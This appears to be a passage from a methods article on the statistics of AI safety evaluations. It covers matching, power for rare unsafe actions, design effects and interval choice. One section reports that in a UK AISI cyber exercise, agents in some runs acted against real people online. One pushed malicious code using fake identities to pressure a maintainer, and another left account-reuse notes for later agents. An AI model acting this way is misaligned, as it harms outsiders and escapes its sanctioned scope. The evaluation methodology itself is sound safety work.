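Evaluators would lose more data if they drew one control for each study completion, but they can avoid this loss, unlike the other two. They would keep 90 of the 200 controls in bin 3 and 70 of the 100 in bin 4, leaving on average only 3.7 of the six unsafe controls.

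Bins without events still count as zeros in a matched gap measured in percentage points, and the usual standard error formula assigns those zeros no uncertainty. But in bin 1, a true unsafe rate of 14% would produce no unsafe actions in 20 completions about 5% of the time.

### One control or many

In the version of the 500-item example where memorization had a real effect, the matched gap was 11.7 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 20.7. If the evaluators keep only one control per flagged item, they discard 380 results they already have. The gap is still 11.7 points on average, but its standard error rises from 4.6 to 6.1 points, and the interval widens to about −0.4 to 23.7, which includes zero.

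Extra controls help less and less as their number grows. Suppose there are $n$ study items, $m$ controls for each, and the same outcome variance $\sigma^2$ in both groups. The variance of the gap is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mn}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With unlimited controls, the variance would fall to $\sigma^2/n$. With $m$ controls per study item, the precision (one divided by the variance) is therefore $m/(m+1)$ of the maximum possible for this study group. One control per study item gives 50% of that maximum, two give 67%, four give 80% and ten give 91%. Beyond four or five, evaluators usually gain more by finding new study items than by adding controls.

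The rule also assumes that the controls are spread across the bins in the same way as the study items. The 500-item test has 7.3 controls per flagged item, which should give 88% of the maximum precision. The actual figure is 79% because two-thirds of the flagged items are easy, and the easy bin has only 2.75 controls for each of them. The hard bin already has 22 per flagged item, so adding more controls there would barely improve precision.

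### When matching makes an estimate more precise

Matching can also improve precision. In the same example, the standard error is 5.2 points for the raw gap and 4.6 for the matched gap with all controls kept. Pass rates differ so much between easy and hard items that comparing within bins removes a large source of random variation. If both groups were a quarter easy, a quarter medium and half hard, with pass rates of 90%, 60% and 20%, matching would reduce the variance by 35%, roughly as much as adding 50% more items would.

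*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a similar gain on real results. Scores on 40 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Weighting the results to a fixed mix of difficulties reduced this to about 5.5 points, even when the tasks came from only a few code repositories.

Comparing two models on the same items can be even more efficient. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) studied 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. A test that treated the two models' results as independent needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a test that paired the results by item, because the models tend to succeed on the same items.

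The gain in precision from matching on difficulty nearly disappears when the outcome is rare. Suppose the unsafe rate is 0.5%, 1% and 4.5% in three bins of equal size, for an average of 2%. The rate is nine times higher in the hardest bin than in the easiest, but matching reduces the variance by only 1.6%, because nearly all of the variance comes from chance within each bin. Matching is still useful for removing bias, but evaluators should not expect it to make estimates of rare outcomes much more precise.

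### Detecting a difference between 2% and 0.5%

Suppose a model acts unsafely in 2% of completions with some feature and 0.5% of those without it. A standard formula gives the number of completions needed in each group for 80% power at the 5% significance level, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The result is about 860 per group, with 17 unsafe actions expected with the feature and 4 without it. If both rates were ten times lower, the evaluators would need about 8,700 per group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula for two models that answer the same questions, and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions. That advice comes from an example about detecting a 3-point difference in ordinary scores, so 1,000 questions may be too few for rare outcomes.

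If matching leaves 200 completions in each group, the expected number of unsafe actions falls to 4 in the study group and 1 in the control group. The control group will have none 37% of the time. Fisher's exact test suits such small counts because it calculates the exact probability of each split of events between the groups if the feature made no difference. When the controls have no unsafe actions, the study group needs at least six for a significant result, and it has that many only 21% of the time. Over all possible results, the test's power to detect this fourfold difference in the rate of unsafe actions is about 10%.

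A group with no observed events could still have a substantial underlying rate. If the true rate were 1.5%, evaluators would see no unsafe actions in 200 completions about 5% of the time, so zero in 200 does not rule out a rate of up to about 1.5%. A report that gives only "0%" can badly mislead readers.

The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed rate, often misses the true rate when the outcome is rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that the interval has zero width when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. In their simulations with 100 questions and true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With 200 completions and a true rate of 0.5%, the observed count is zero about 37% of the time, so at least that share of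 intervals must miss the true rate.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For zero events in 200, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.9%. Its upper limit is higher than 1.5% because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. They advise against the normal approximation below a few hundred items, but for rare outcomes the number of events is a better guide than the number of items. Even a group of 860 completions will contain only about four events if the rate is 0.5%.

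### Why repeated completions do not replace new items

Running each item many times looks like a cheap way to reach 860 completions. But completions of the same item tend to have the same outcome, because some items provoke unsafe actions and others don't. If each item has $k$ completions and the correlation between two completions of the same item is $r$, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent completions by the *design effect*:

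$$1+(k-1)r$$

Suppose one item in ten provokes an unsafe action in 20% of completions and the others never do. The overall rate is then 2%, and the correlation $r$ between completions of the same item is 0.18. With ten completions per item, the design effect is 2.65, so 860 completions of 86 items provide about as much information as 324 independent completions. To match 860 independent completions, the evaluators would need 228 items with ten completions each. Running more completions on the same 86 items would not be enough, because each item can provide at most as much information as $1/r$ independent completions, or about 5.4 here.

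Miller considers a similar case for ordinary scores. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer to each question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, four answers reduce it by half, and unlimited answers would reduce it by only two-thirds. In an example with two models and 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from about 13 points to about 7.5, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6. Extra answers help more when each item supplies answers for both groups, because differences between items then cancel out.

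New items can also be too similar to add much information. On GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each school maths problem by changing details such as its numbers, Qiu compared 100 problems from 100 templates with ten variants from each of ten templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points with 100 templates and 9.24 with ten. These results come from one small maths model, and the correlation within a template was unusually high, at about 0.74. Reading-comprehension tests, which ask several questions about each passage, show the same effect. For the benchmark DROP, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, so its 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

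Evaluators should not apply the design effect to difficulty bins, because that treats the bins as a random sample of levels, as if another test might have a quite different mix. Kotawala treated subjects as clusters on MMLU-Pro and found that the number of questions needed to confirm one 6.6-point gap rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. When he used four difficulty levels as the clusters instead, none of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard met the standard he had set.

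A matched comparison holds the mix of items fixed. In an experiment by Qiu on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between samples, and 99% of the time when it was fixed. Evaluators should therefore correct for items that share a template, repository or passage within a bin, but not for differences between bins.

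### A trial with nine successes

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in the randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and leading language models, and the other only the internet. The trial did not match on difficulty, and did not need to, because both groups had the same tasks and the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

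The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with language models greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The researchers planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, which would have required about 75 people per group for 90% power. When success turned out to be rare, they replaced the original normal-approximation test with Fisher's exact test before they knew who was in which group.

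The researchers later used the success rate observed in the internet-only group to calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. A direct calculation for their one-sided Fisher's exact test gives lower figures, about 23% and just under 60%. The trial would have needed roughly 440 people per group for 90% power to detect a doubling.

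Such a calculation is informative because it uses a fixed effect size. Calculating power from the effect a study observed adds no information beyond its p-value, and Kotawala also warns against this misuse.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the study. They assumed that the effects of language models on different tasks are related, so a task with many successes can inform the estimate for one with few. Much of this information came from cell culture, where the success rate was 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that language models multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

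For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling the tasks therefore made a large reduction in success much less plausible, but it lowered the upper limit only from 2.62 to 2.35. The upper limit matters most in biosecurity, because people want to know how much help a model might give. The estimate also depends on the assumption that help with one task is evidence about help with another. The transcripts give some reason to doubt this, because the models gave useful instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong sequences for molecular cloning.

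The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the steps, more people completed the step in the language-model group than in the control group. A statistical model of this progress estimated an 81–96% probability, depending on the task, that language models helped people advance further. Measuring progress uses information from everyone who failed, although getting further does not necessarily lead to finishing.

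### UK AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it.

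The overall rate is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval from 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. AISI counted 19 actions, but several came from the same run, so the run is the better unit of analysis.

Task difficulty could be part of the explanation, because in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive solutions, but some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI did not match the runs on difficulty, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few events.

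Sorting the 122 runs evenly into five difficulty bins would put about 24 runs in each bin, and an average of two of those would include unsanctioned actions. With two such runs out of 24, the interval for the rate is about 2% to 26%, which is too wide to show how the rate changes with difficulty.

A comparison between models would rely on even less data. Nine of Anthropic's 43 Mythos 5 runs involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The odds ratio is 9, with an approximate interval from 1.1 to 75. Five equal bins would each contain about nine Mythos 5 runs and seven GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Only the bin with the single GPT-5.6 Sol event would contribute to the denominator of the Mantel-Haenszel estimate. If that run had involved no unsanctioned action, the denominator would be zero and the estimated odds ratio infinite.

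Even these figures probably overstate the evidence, because the ten runs are not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Sorting the runs by difficulty would not correct for this.

### Ways to recover power

Keeping all the controls is usually the best remedy, because it requires no new evaluation runs if the results already exist. With rates of 2% and 0.5%, it can help far more than you would expect from the $m/(m+1)$ rule.

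| Completions with the feature | Controls | Test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | Fisher's exact | 10% |
| 200 | 200 | Mid-p version | 18% |
| 200 | 800 | Fisher's exact | 46% |

With 800 controls, the expected number of unsafe actions among them rises from one to four, and the chance of seeing none falls to 2%. The extra controls help much less if the study group is the safer one. If the rate of unsafe actions is 0.5% in the 200 study completions and 2% in the 800 controls, power is only about 17%, because the small number of events in the study group limits it.

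The choice of test also affects power. Fisher's exact test keeps the false-positive rate below the nominal 5%, and with counts this small the rate falls below 2%, which reduces the test's power. The mid-p version is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the observed result, but it no longer guarantees the 5% limit. In Kotawala's simulations of paired comparisons, the mid-p version's false-positive rate stayed within 0.8 percentage points of 5%. Those simulations used pass rates of 50% to 90%, so they only weakly support using it for rare events.

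Using fewer bins recovers some lost events but also reintroduces differences in difficulty. In the invented safety test, merging bins 4 and 5 would bring back the five unsafe actions from bin 5 and raise the odds ratio from 1.1 to 1.5. But every added completion comes from the harder half of the merged bin and none is a control, so difficulty alone could explain the increase. Merging is safer when both groups have a similar spread of difficulty within the merged bin.

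A Bayesian model can combine sparse bins without treating them as identical, as Hong and colleagues did with tasks. It estimates how much the effect varies between bins and moves each bin's estimate toward the average. With only a few events, though, the model can't estimate that variation precisely, so the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand. Evaluators who use such a model should rerun it with other assumptions and report whether the upper limit changes.

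Graded outcomes, which record steps toward an unsafe action as well as the action itself, can add more information than any change of method. Suppose a model usually looks for a way around a restriction before it acts unsafely, and it looks for one in 20% of completions with the feature and 10% of those without it. Two hundred completions in each group would then give about 80% power to detect the difference. However, a feature can make a model more likely to look for a way around a restriction without making it more likely to use one. Evaluators should choose the intermediate step before they see the results and report the rare outcome alongside it.

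If evaluators can still collect data, they can run more completions where there are few matches. In the invented safety test, 980 completions, almost two-thirds of the budget, went to two bins with no unsafe actions. At bin 4's 4% rate, the same number of completions would have produced about 39 unsafe actions. Oversampling hard items does not bias the matched gap if evaluators keep the original bin weights. They should also decide in advance when to stop, because adding completions until a difference becomes significant produces too many false positives. According to Kotawala, a test that allows for continuous checking needs about 2.15 times as many items on MMLU-Pro.

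Evaluators who plan the match before collecting data can estimate how many completions they will need in total. To detect 2% against 0.5%, they need 860 matched completions in each group. If a quarter of the study completions will fall outside the overlap, they need about 1,150 completions with the feature. With ten completions per item and a design effect of 2.65, they need about 3,040, from 304 items. If only 6% of completions have the feature, as with the signs of test recognition that Heidari and colleagues found in Olmo3-32B, they would have to collect about 50,000 completions. Using several controls for each study completion would lower that number, but it would still be large.

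Existing results can supply some of the figures for such a plan. Qiu used ten randomly chosen public submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the spread of a typical score among the other 119 would change if tasks were drawn from fewer repositories. The median prediction was within 3% whenever the tasks came from at least two repositories. Rates of rare events are much harder to plan from. At a true rate of 0.5%, a pilot of 50 completions has a 78% chance of containing no events, and the biology trial shows how far off even a careful forecast can be. It is therefore sensible to calculate power for rates several times lower than expected, both for each difficulty bin and for the total.
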